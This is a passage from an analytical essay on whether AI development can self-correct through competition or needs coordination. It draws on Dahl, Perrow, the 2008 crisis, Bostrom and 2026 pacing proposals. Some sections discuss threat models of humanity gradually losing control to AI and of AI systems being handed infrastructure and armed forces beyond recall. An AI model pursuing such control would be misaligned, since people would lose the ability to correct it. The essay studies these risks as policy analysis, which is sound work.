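Robert Dahl, whose four ways of controlling large decisions appeared earlier, defended pluralism, the view that power in America was widely shared. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), he argued that believers in a ruling elite had made their theory impossible to refute. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, believers can always say that hidden leaders stand behind them, and if those fail the test, that others stand behind those. Dahl proposed that researchers identify the supposed elite precisely, collect important decisions on which it wanted something different from other groups, and check whether it regularly got its way. He found it astounding that Mills had not seriously tried to examine such cases.

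This criticism is largely fair. Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research*, defends Mills's general approach but concedes that Mills studied no decisions. Mills counted who held the wealth and the high offices and inferred that these people ruled. Domhoff considers that reasonable evidence, and notes that Dahl's preferred evidence is also flawed, because politicians disguise how they reach decisions and the records come out years later. He also argues that Mills overrated the generals, whom civilian leaders quickly dismiss when they disagree, neglected Congress and the parties, and wrongly believed that business and organised labour had reached a lasting truce. In Domhoff's view, Mills's largest mistake was to think that no new power could arise from below. Within a decade of Mills's book, black churches in the South had helped to build a movement that changed national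 law.

His forecasts did no better. In *The Causes of World War Three* (1958), Mills warned that the leaders of both superpowers were drifting into nuclear war, but no nuclear war followed.

Vietnam is a harder case for both sides. President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers decided to escalate the war in 1965, as Mills would have expected, but there is little sign that corporations or generals dictated the decision, and the generals often complained that Johnson held them back. Voters then corrected the decision, as Dahl would have expected, but it took eight years. Johnson gave up his campaign for re-election in 1968 after a critic of the war nearly beat him in the New Hampshire primary, and American troops left in 1973. By then the war had killed about 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese.

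So Dahl's argument against a united elite holds, but self-correction can fail without one. Five rival leaders who detest one another can still make decisions that no voter, court or customer can reverse in time. Their rivalry can also help the public correct them. Domhoff argues that the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which workers and black Americans had fought for, became law only when rich Northerners and rich Southerners disagreed about them. If the same is true of AI, the public has its best chance to correct the labs when the labs disagree, and could lose that chance if they form a common front.

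Dahl also changed his mind about business. In 1976 he and Lindblom wrote that companies hold a privileged position in a market economy, because governments need them to invest and must offer them inducements. John Manley's *Neo-Pluralism* argued that this concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of their theory. A company in that position does not have to lobby, because officials who want growth will anticipate what it needs.

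### Five claims that evidence could refute

Without the united elite, the argument comes down to five claims:

1. A few decisions, each of them large, determine the outcome.
2. The people who make those decisions tend to make the same mistakes.
3. The economy, politics and the military are so tightly connected that a failure in one spreads to the others.
4. Those who need correcting can influence those who should correct them.
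5. Mistakes do irreversible harm before corrections arrive.

The argument doesn't need all five claims to be true, and it depends mostly on the one about speed. If each claim independently has an 80% chance of being true, all five together have only a 33% chance. But a lab that could do irreversible harm within days would be a problem even if its rivals never made the same mistakes and its regulator were incorruptible. If there is plenty of time to correct mistakes, the first four claims imply only that mistakes will do a lot of damage.

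It is already clear that the top decisions about AI are few. The remaining claims need more work.

### Why a few similar errors don't cancel out

Defenders of competition often hope that errors will average out, as they do when a large crowd guesses the weight of an ox. How well this works depends on how many guesses there are and how alike they are.

Suppose that *N* people each choose a speed for AI development and the result depends on the average of their choices. Each misses the best speed by an error with mean 0 and variance 1, and any two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum contains *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each of the latter equal to *r*. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

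[*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*] / *N*² = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*.

The part (1 − *r*)/*N* shrinks as more people take part. The part *r*, which comes from whatever misleads all of them, never does. The square root of the whole expression is the typical error:

| Number of decisions | Independent errors (*r* = 0) | Shared errors (*r* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

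In the table, a thousand independent decisions produce a typical error of 0.03, while five decisions with some shared error produce 0.66, about twenty times as much. Making the five labs' decisions independent would lower the error to 0.45, whereas adding 995 more labs with the same habits would lower it only to 0.55. This suggests that the digital monoculture Corrigan worries about is a more serious problem for self-correction than the small number of competitors.

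Nobody has measured *r* for the decisions of lab executives, and 0.3 is only an illustration, but there is some evidence about their products. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models that make the same mistakes are poor at catching each other's. This doesn't show that their developers make the same strategic mistakes, although the developers recruit from the same small pool of researchers and watch the same rankings.

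The bottom row of the table weakens the case for a coordinator. A single decision-maker no wiser than one lab has a typical error of 1.00, which is worse than the 0.66 for five labs with shared errors. A coordinator therefore has to do better than a single lab in some specific way. It might average the advice of all five labs, which would bring its error back to 0.66, or it might count harm to outsiders that each lab ignores. Although the table gives a reason to doubt the labs' collective judgment, it doesn't show that a coordinator would do better.

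The average may also be the wrong measure. Suppose that one careless release is enough for a disaster, and that each of five labs has a 10% chance of making one. The chance that at least one lab is careless is 41% if their errors are independent, but only 10% if all five always err together. Here shared judgement reduces the danger, and having more labs able to cause a disaster increases it. But shared judgement also makes a careless release harder to catch, because when all five labs make the same error, none of them can see it. If their errors were independent, all five would be careless at once only one time in 100,000, so a careful lab would almost always be left to raise the alarm.

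### Tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow stated the claim about connected systems most exactly in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 the pumps that sent water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed after maintenance, so the water could not get through. A relief valve opened as it should have but then stuck open, and a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. Believing the reactor held too much water, they cut the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

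Each of these faults was minor, and the engineers had planned for most of them individually. Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. It was interactively complex, meaning its parts could affect one another in ways nobody had anticipated or could see at the time. It was also tightly coupled, meaning one step followed another quickly, in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes if something went wrong. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its departments constantly affect one another in unexpected ways with little consequence, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow called accidents normal in systems with both properties, by which he meant inevitable in the long run, though not necessarily frequent.

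He then argued that some systems need two conflicting kinds of control, which is a problem for both sides of the AI dispute. People can handle surprises in a complex system only if those on the spot are free to investigate and improvise, so control must be decentralised. A tightly coupled system leaves no time for that, so it needs drilled responses directed by a central authority. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both kinds of control at once, and Perrow thought no organisation could provide them. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

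Todd La Porte and other Berkeley researchers answered that some organisations run dangerous systems with very few accidents. On aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, they found constant training, overlapping checks, and junior staff who could halt an operation. Scott Sagan tested both theories on the record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the Berkeley theory to do better, but the archives contained many more close calls than it would predict. Still, none of those close calls led to an accidental nuclear explosion. Perrow's defenders can always attribute a good record to luck, which makes his theory somewhat hard to disprove. Dahl made a similar objection to Mills's theory.

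The more useful lesson for AI labs from the carriers may be how often their crews practise. A flight deck crew launches the same aircraft thousands of times, whereas a lab trains a given frontier model once, and the next model has abilities the lab's staff have not handled before.

Perrow wrote mostly about plants, ships and aircraft, so extending his theory to a whole society is an analogy. Much of society is loosely coupled by design. Legislatures deliberate, courts hear appeals, and hospitals wait years before buying new tools, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan find slow institutions reassuring. The claim about coupling becomes stronger wherever AI removes those delays. It would be weaker if companies and armies kept a person, a waiting period or an alternative supplier between one automated decision and the next, which would loosen the coupling in a way outsiders could see.

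### Influence and speed

Mills quoted Galbraith's remark that regulatory agencies tend to become either an arm of the industry they regulate or servile to it. Domhoff gives a more careful account of how companies gain influence. They lobby over particular rules, fund the research institutes that draft general policies, run publicity campaigns and give money to candidates. He thinks the publicity mostly just confuses the issues, because public opinion is more independent than critics of business usually assume, and he notes that the candidate with the most money doesn't always win.

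The claim that labs control those meant to correct them would be false if governments regularly imposed burdens that the labs opposed. The American government's order against Fable 5 was one such burden, but a single order doesn't settle the matter, because a government can be hard on one company it dislikes and still be reluctant to slow the whole industry.

Whether a problem gets corrected in time depends on how fast it grows compared with how fast institutions respond. Congress may well catch up with a problem that doubles every two years, since it only doubles between one congressional election and the next, but a problem that doubles every three months grows 256-fold in the same time. A software company can repair a flaw overnight, and defenders of self-correction are right that AI may speed up repairs as well as faults. But the institutions that are supposed to act when companies don't,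 such as courts and legislatures, are among the slowest, since a law takes years and a lawsuit often takes longer.

### The banks in 2008

The 2008 financial crisis fits all five claims. A few very large banks had borrowed heavily to hold assets tied to American mortgages. A bank with $30 of assets for every dollar of its own money loses all of that money if the assets fall by about 3.3%, so its owners seemed certain to watch it closely.

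The banks all pooled thousands of mortgages into securities on the mistaken theory that a default in Florida had little to do with one in Nevada. Rating agencies, which the sellers of the securities paid, accepted the theory. Then house prices fell across the whole country. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate, reported in 2011 that the agency Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

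The damage spread quickly because many of the banks borrowed overnight and had to find new lenders every morning. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day, a large money-market fund that held Lehman's debt announced that its shares were worth less than a dollar, which frightened investors into withdrawing from other funds. The same day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG $85 billion to keep it from failing too.

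Regulators had a chance to intervene before the 2008 financial crisis. In 1998 Brooksley Born, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, proposed looking into derivatives that banks traded privately with one another. The Treasury and Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, opposed her, and in 2000 Congress put most of that market outside the commission's authority. Greenspan believed that banks would protect themselves, but in October 2008 he told a House committee that those who had trusted lenders to protect their own shareholders, himself included, were "in a state of shocked disbelief".

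The reason the banks' self-interest failed matters for AI. One explanation is that executives gained from risks that ruined their companies. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top five executives of Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those of Lehman about $1 billion. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz offered evidence against this explanation in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011). Banks whose chief executives had interests more closely tied to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and the chief executives lost a great deal on shares they could have sold earlier. Both findings can be true, but the second is more troubling for defenders of competition. Liability and insurance make a company pay for risks it knows it is taking, but do much less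 about a risk that nearly everyone in the industry believes is small.

Defenders of markets reply that government support had distorted this one. The government had backed the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and it had arranged a rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008, so lenders had reason to expect help and less reason to be careful. This argument has some merit, but it doesn't explain why so many bankers kept their own fortunes in shares that became worthless. An AI lab that its government considers essential to national security could also expect help.

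The 2008 financial crisis also gives only partial support to the case for central control. Treasury and Federal Reserve officials stopped the panic by command within weeks, after market prices had failed to stop it. But the Federal Reserve was already in charge of much of the system, and its chairman had made the same mistake as the bankers.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues applied this argument to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think humanity could permanently lose control of its future through a long series of ordinary decisions, even if AI systems did what their owners wanted and nobody tried to seize power.

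Like Ball, they think rulers respect people partly because they need them, and they extend this to other institutions. Companies need workers and customers, and cultures last only if people find them worth passing on. Once AI can do the work and produce the culture, institutions can neglect people without harming themselves.

The economy, the state and culture currently correct one another. When an economy treats people badly, they can appeal to the state, and when the state does, they can organise, publish and protest. Kulveit and his colleagues expect the same decline in all three at once. Companies that replace workers with AI grow faster and have more money to influence politics. Governments that depend on those companies for revenue, and fear other governments that have such companies, hesitate to restrain their own. AI-made media also influence what citizens come to want.

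Unlike Mills's account, this one doesn't depend on a few large decisions. Thousands of managers and officials could bring about the result through small, individually sensible choices, in the incremental style that Lindblom recommended. Coordinating the top decisions perfectly, and making every lab train its models at a safe pace, would delay the process but might not stop it.

Critics of this argument reply that if everyone had a faithful and capable AI assistant, people would see what was happening and could act together to prevent it. The weak point is the assumption that they could act together. A manager who understands the danger perfectly will still lose business to a rival who automates first, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Advice from AI assistants helps only if it also makes agreements easier to reach and keep.

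Others say that people could live on what they own. Pensioners already produce little, and in many countries they live well because they have savings and can vote. But pensions depend on a state that enforces property rights and collects taxes, and that state still needs the pensioners' working children. Kulveit's later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), complains that replies like this keep moving the problem elsewhere. People who worry about the economy are told that the state will redistribute, and when they ask why it would, the answer relies on something else that AI is also weakening.

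Dahl would ask what evidence could prove Kulveit and his colleagues wrong. They suggest measures, such as the share of national income that goes to AI rather than to human labour or other capital, but they don't say at what level the loss of influence becomes irreversible. If AI's share rose for decades while people's influence held steady, that would count heavily against their argument.

Oil states are the nearest existing test, since their rulers can pay for a government without taxing many workers. *The Oil Curse* (2012), by the political scientist Michael Ross, found that oil-producing countries in the developing world were 50% more likely than others to have autocratic rulers. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, followed countries over more than a century and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally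 make them less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, much depends on how strong a country's institutions are before the money arrives. But even Norway's government still needed Norwegians to staff its schools, ministries and army.

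## The case for coordinating the top decisions

If competitors cannot correct a competition from inside, someone has to change its rules. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made the most general version of this argument, which applies well beyond AI, two decades before the AI labs took it up.

### From competition to a single authority

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines advanced minds, some of them perhaps software copies of human brains, competing for resources. Some of these minds spend part of their time on friendship, humour and art, while others only work and multiply. In his bleakest version, minds keep replacing parts of themselves with cheaper modules they buy, until the economy is still productive but nobody in it is conscious.

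One group could come to own nearly everything without attacking or cheating anyone. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. The first spends some of its income on things it enjoys and grows by 5% a year, while the second reinvests everything and grows by 10%. The second group owns 91% of the wealth after 50 years and 99% after 100. A yearly levy of about 4.5% on the second group's wealth would keep the two level, but only if that group could not move somewhere without a levy. Bostrom concluded that only coordination across the whole competition could protect what people value.

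*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander popularized the argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch, a god of child sacrifice whom he borrowed from an Allen Ginsberg poem, stands for any system that its own members hate and cannot escape. One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma among 1,000 fish farms on a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if nobody filters, nobody earns anything. If every farm runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700. The farmers sign a pact to filter, but one stays out. He saves $300, loses only $1 to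 his own waste, and earns $999, so the others start to follow him.

Alexander also asked why the world is not already much worse. His answers were that people sometimes have resources to spare, that human bodies have physical limits, that competition often gives customers what they want, and that people do manage to coordinate. AI most directly weakens the constraint set by physical limits, because software does not get tired.

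Bostrom and Alexander make a strong case that competition can go badly wrong and stay wrong, but their case for a single authority is weaker. The fish farmers need a fine of more than $299. Whoever collects it doesn't need to own the lake or make any of the farmers' other decisions. Thomas Schelling described a similar case in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Many professional ice hockey players privately wanted everyone to wear helmets but played without one because the others did. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979, and its teams went on competing as hard as before.

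Bostrom's definition of a singleton also makes his conclusion milder than it sounds. A singleton could be a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, but also a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that spreads because its followers favour one another. These all count as singletons because they can solve global coordination problems, so the claim that only a singleton can solve such problems is nearly true by definition.

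The argument is harder to dismiss when the competitors are states. The league could require helmets because it had authority over the teams, and a government can fine a fish farm, but nobody has authority over both the United States and China. A rule for both must either be one that each prefers to keep as long as the other does, or be enforced by a stronger body. Bostrom saw a risk in the second option. When a state ruins its economy, rivals overtake it, people leave, and reformers can look to better-run countries as models, but none of these remedies would exist under a bad singleton. He still thought a singleton would probably form eventually.

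The argument therefore supports a rule that covers all the competitors. The US government could set a rule for all American labs. A rule that also covers Chinese labs needs a different basis, and the 2026 proposals differ mainly in how much they depend on such a basis.

### The employees' request

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the mildest proposal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this automation.

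The signatories wanted to make it possible for somebody to decide how fast AI may take over AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down, and they left open who would decide. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, which would matter in a stag hunt. He also wanted the labs to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

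The statement left out what a brake would do. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, tried to fill that in with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would have the government specify in advance the point at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. If a company crossed it, the government would give the company reasons to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster. They weren't certain that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they recommended only preparations worth making anyway.

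### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei proposed pacing AI development as well as building the means to do so. Pacing, as he uses the term, means that companies take the time they need to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. It does not mean halting training. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment.

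His first step was for each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, a team from an outside organisation with ongoing access much like an employee's. He gave the example of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods and finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks similarly. Evaluators would make it easier for one lab to believe another's promises, though they would not decide how fast any lab develops AI. Anthropic committed to this step alone and asked governments to require it of the others.

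In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because rivals who agree to slow down together can run into legal trouble. Since laws take time, Amodei wanted the companies to start on voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

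This part of the plan gives the industry the most say over its own limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that a race for market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he objected to the industry regulating itself, and he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

The third step was for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei briefly raised a worldwide pause but thought it unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. In the meantime he would keep the democracies' lead as large as possible by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and stopping rivals from stealing or distilling models. Asking China to cooperate while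 trying to hold it back creates some tension. Fist and colleagues, who also want to extend the American lead, argue that a longer lead would provide more time and give the United States more to bargain with.

Amodei may need the third step more than his plan suggests. He hopes to gain a year or two, but the American lead is only about nine months, counting unreleased models. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs would slow down too if they had fewer American advances to follow. It estimates that limiting American labs' computing power, or their use of AI in research, would therefore shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Waiting longer to release finished models would probably preserve the lead, but it would not slow progress inside the labs, which worries Amodei most.

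### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave more of the decisions to the government. He outlined a law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, but only through a well-defined administrative process.
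3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company must wait before it uses a much more capable new model to improve future ones.
5. The government can block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The law would cover when labs train and release models and how much AI may contribute to building its successors, but not which weapons a government builds with AI. In September, Amodei wanted companies to agree among themselves on limits to their progress, but under this law an agency would make the final decision. He presented the federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Democrats, who have been more interested in such a law than Republicans, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules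 as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

The fourth and newest element concerns recursive self-improvement, which Amodei treats as a matter of degree. At one end, labs have for years used AI to write code that filters data, and at the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without human intervention or understanding. He would keep companies away from that second end with a waiting period that starts at perhaps 60 to 90 days and that an agency could lengthen. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself.

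A lab whose AI could build a better successor in a week might complete 52 rounds of self-improvement a year. It could manage about four with a 90-day wait after each round, or about six with a 60-day wait, however fast its models worked. The wait gives people time to study each model before it shapes the next. The rule would delay progress less than these numbers suggest, because a lab could keep building with its older models while it waits. It might also improve its models in many small steps and argue that none was a significant advance.

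The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimated the delay in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group generously assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. In its model, a 60 to 90 day wait delayed full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and delayed AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The group stresses that these figures are very uncertain, but they are well below Amodei's year or two.

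Lifland would rather cap the computing power that labs spend on AI research than have a rule that lets a model through once its safeguards are good enough. A cap involves fewer judgement calls, since scientists cannot yet reliably measure how good safeguards are. He still wants the government to have the power to block a model, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

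Amodei rejected a complete pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants to know which reason matters most, so he asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, he and people who want a pause disagree mostly about whether China would join, and if he wouldn't, they also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Lifland suspects they do disagree about the danger, because he thinks researchers need many years, not one or two, to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe.

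### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's shorter statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They went further than Amodei in one respect, proposing limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, even if developers succeed in aligning it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman added that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

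Their second principle resembles Amodei's fifth, in that developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. For the first threshold they would look mainly at monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. To define the thresholds, they suggested perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. If a model always gives a probability of 1/8 to the word that comes next, its perplexity is 8, and a perfect predictor's is 1. In general it is

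exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next.

Companies cannot easily dispute a perplexity score, provided that everybody uses the same secret text and counts words in the same way. But labs now improve models a great deal after the first stage of training by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A threshold based on perplexity alone would miss that improvement, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other tests as well.

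The statement contains no number for any threshold, and Altman and Brockman did not propose anyone to enforce one. They complained that OpenAI had put itself at a real competitive disadvantage by pausing work on its most capable models in September without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores over time gives rivals a little assurance, which helps in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

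### A deal between Washington and Beijing

In July, Lifland and five colleagues had already proposed a limit with dates and a decision-maker. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detailed scenario called Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese trade report, describes a timetable in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop developing new models, while people go on using existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development. The consortium gradually lets AI rise to the level of top human experts by 2035, then holds it there while researchers perfect ways to train honest AI systems and verify that they are safe. It relaxes the limit from 2040.

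Under this plan, governments rather than labs decide when to train and how capable a model may become. They also make Altman and Brockman's limit relative to people specific by barring any model from exceeding the best human experts for a decade. The plan would sacrifice less economically than its critics tend to assume. In the scenario, AI does about 85% of all work by 2035 and the economy grows by roughly 100% a year.

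Two rival governments might never agree to this. The columnist in Semafor's *View* thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Kokotajlo and colleagues have a fallback, Plan B, in which the United States develops AI as slowly as it can without losing to China and tries to slow China down. Lifland would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious. A pause could reassure China enough to cooperate if the two countries are in a stag hunt, but it would give China a chance to catch up if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

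### Halting superintelligence

The strongest proposals would stop anyone from building superintelligence until the world is ready, or forever. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw it permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). By passing it, Congress would make the decision for every American lab, but not for Chinese labs.

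In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for decades, drafted a treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 took in 2022. The coalition would track AI chips to enforce the limit. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, since better methods could let a lab do more with less computing. People could keep using today's safe applications. Scher and his colleagues admitted that the political will for such a treaty did not exist. Lifland considers their plan an acceptable alternative to his own.

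Anyone who proposes a temporary halt also has to say who could end it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a petition whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. Those conditions are sensible, but the petition did not say who would judge whether they had been met. A government that thought it was losing the race would have a strong reason to declare that they had.

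### A shared rule and a single developer

People often use "coordination" to mean either many developers obeying a common rule or a single developer or ruler making the decisions, which is centralisation. The AI Futures Project's Plan A involves a great deal of coordination in the first sense, but in one respect it does the opposite of centralising, because it would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

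Centralising AI development within one country does not guarantee coordination between countries. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Such a programme could end the race among American labs, but the commission wanted it to win the race with China.

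In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed allowing only one international institution to develop advanced AI. This would remove the temptation to race, but also the rivals who might notice the institution's mistakes.

A common rule leaves more room for error, especially when it sets a minimum. If Amodei's waiting period is too short, a careful lab can still wait longer, though it may lose ground by doing so. If the period is too long, every lab moves too slowly, and patients wait longer for new medicines. But nobody has to judge which lab should win, and labs working under the same minimum can still try different approaches to safety.

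The most extreme form of centralisation would put AI itself in charge. Alexander ended his essay by hoping for a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to end destructive competition for good. In 2026 critics coined the word "handoverism" for plans of this kind. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know the public does not want this but have no better plan. He thinks the only less bad alternative is not to build superintelligence. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, denies that AI developers agree on a handover. Altman and Brockman insist that people stay in control, which seems partly a response to the same charge.

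Plan A does not settle this dispute, because after 2040 its consortium would let AI systems take control of infrastructure and armed forces once people had verified that the systems were safe. If that verification was wrong, the consortium might be unable to regain control.

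## The case against coordination from the top

Plan A would need a body strong enough to hold every AI developer at a fixed level of capability for years. Some people would rather live with the race than with such a body, and others object even to the milder law that Amodei wants. Critics often combine their objections, but these rest on different facts. One is that limits on AI development would mainly protect the companies that asked for them. Another is that whoever enforced the limits could abuse that power. A third is that when everybody follows one rule, nobody can see that the rule is wrong.

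### Rules that industries want

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation and profits from it. A state can forbid newcomers, which no company can do. The board that regulated American airlines had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed trucking companies had fallen for decades, although the freight they carried grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications for licences arrived each year. Oil companies had won import quotas that cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Stigler argued that refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every new refiner.

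Bruce Yandle described learning the same lesson in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He joined a federal agency in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. Many of them already knew it, and some industry representatives feared that he would get rid of costly rules. He compared this with laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more liquor when the bars are shut. Politicians can most easily pass a rule that addresses a real public concern and also makes money for someone.

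Critics of Amodei's plan invoked Yandle almost at once. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, remarks that in this case the preacher and the bootlegger are the same person. Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators and then asks governments to impose them on its competitors, a strategy that economists call raising rivals' costs. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, adds a financial motive. Training ever-larger models is expensive, and an agreed slowdown would let the leading labs spend less without fear that a more ambitious competitor would overtake them.

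The magazine also compares Amodei's plan with the American railway cartels. The railways lobbied for laws that made them publish their rates, so that none could secretly undercut the others. Inspection can thus hold a cartel together as well as reassure the hunters in a stag hunt. Sellers in a price cartel face a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers are better off when the sellers fail to cooperate. People outside the labs would gain from a slowdown only if the danger outweighs what they lose by waiting. The cartel objection depends heavily on how dangerous AI is, and Il Foglio complains that Amodei never explains how he arrived at his forecast of a swarm that takes over the internet.

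Stigler's theory is too sweeping to settle the matter. Fifty years after he published it, an otherwise admiring article in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the theory's five core weaknesses. Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman prefers a milder version, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Rules that improve safety can still favour large companies, as when small banks closed under the cost of the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. Anthropic's gain from a rule is therefore a reason to look hard at the rule's design, but weak evidence that the rule is useless.

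The design of a limit matters because some limits hurt the leaders most. An airline licence kept newcomers out, whereas Amodei's waiting period would not constrain a lab without a much more capable model. Thresholds that exempt small companies can still protect the leaders, since they start to apply just when a small company becomes a threat. Who sets the thresholds also matters. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a lab that helps define a safety threshold has some influence over whether and when a competitor's model passes it.

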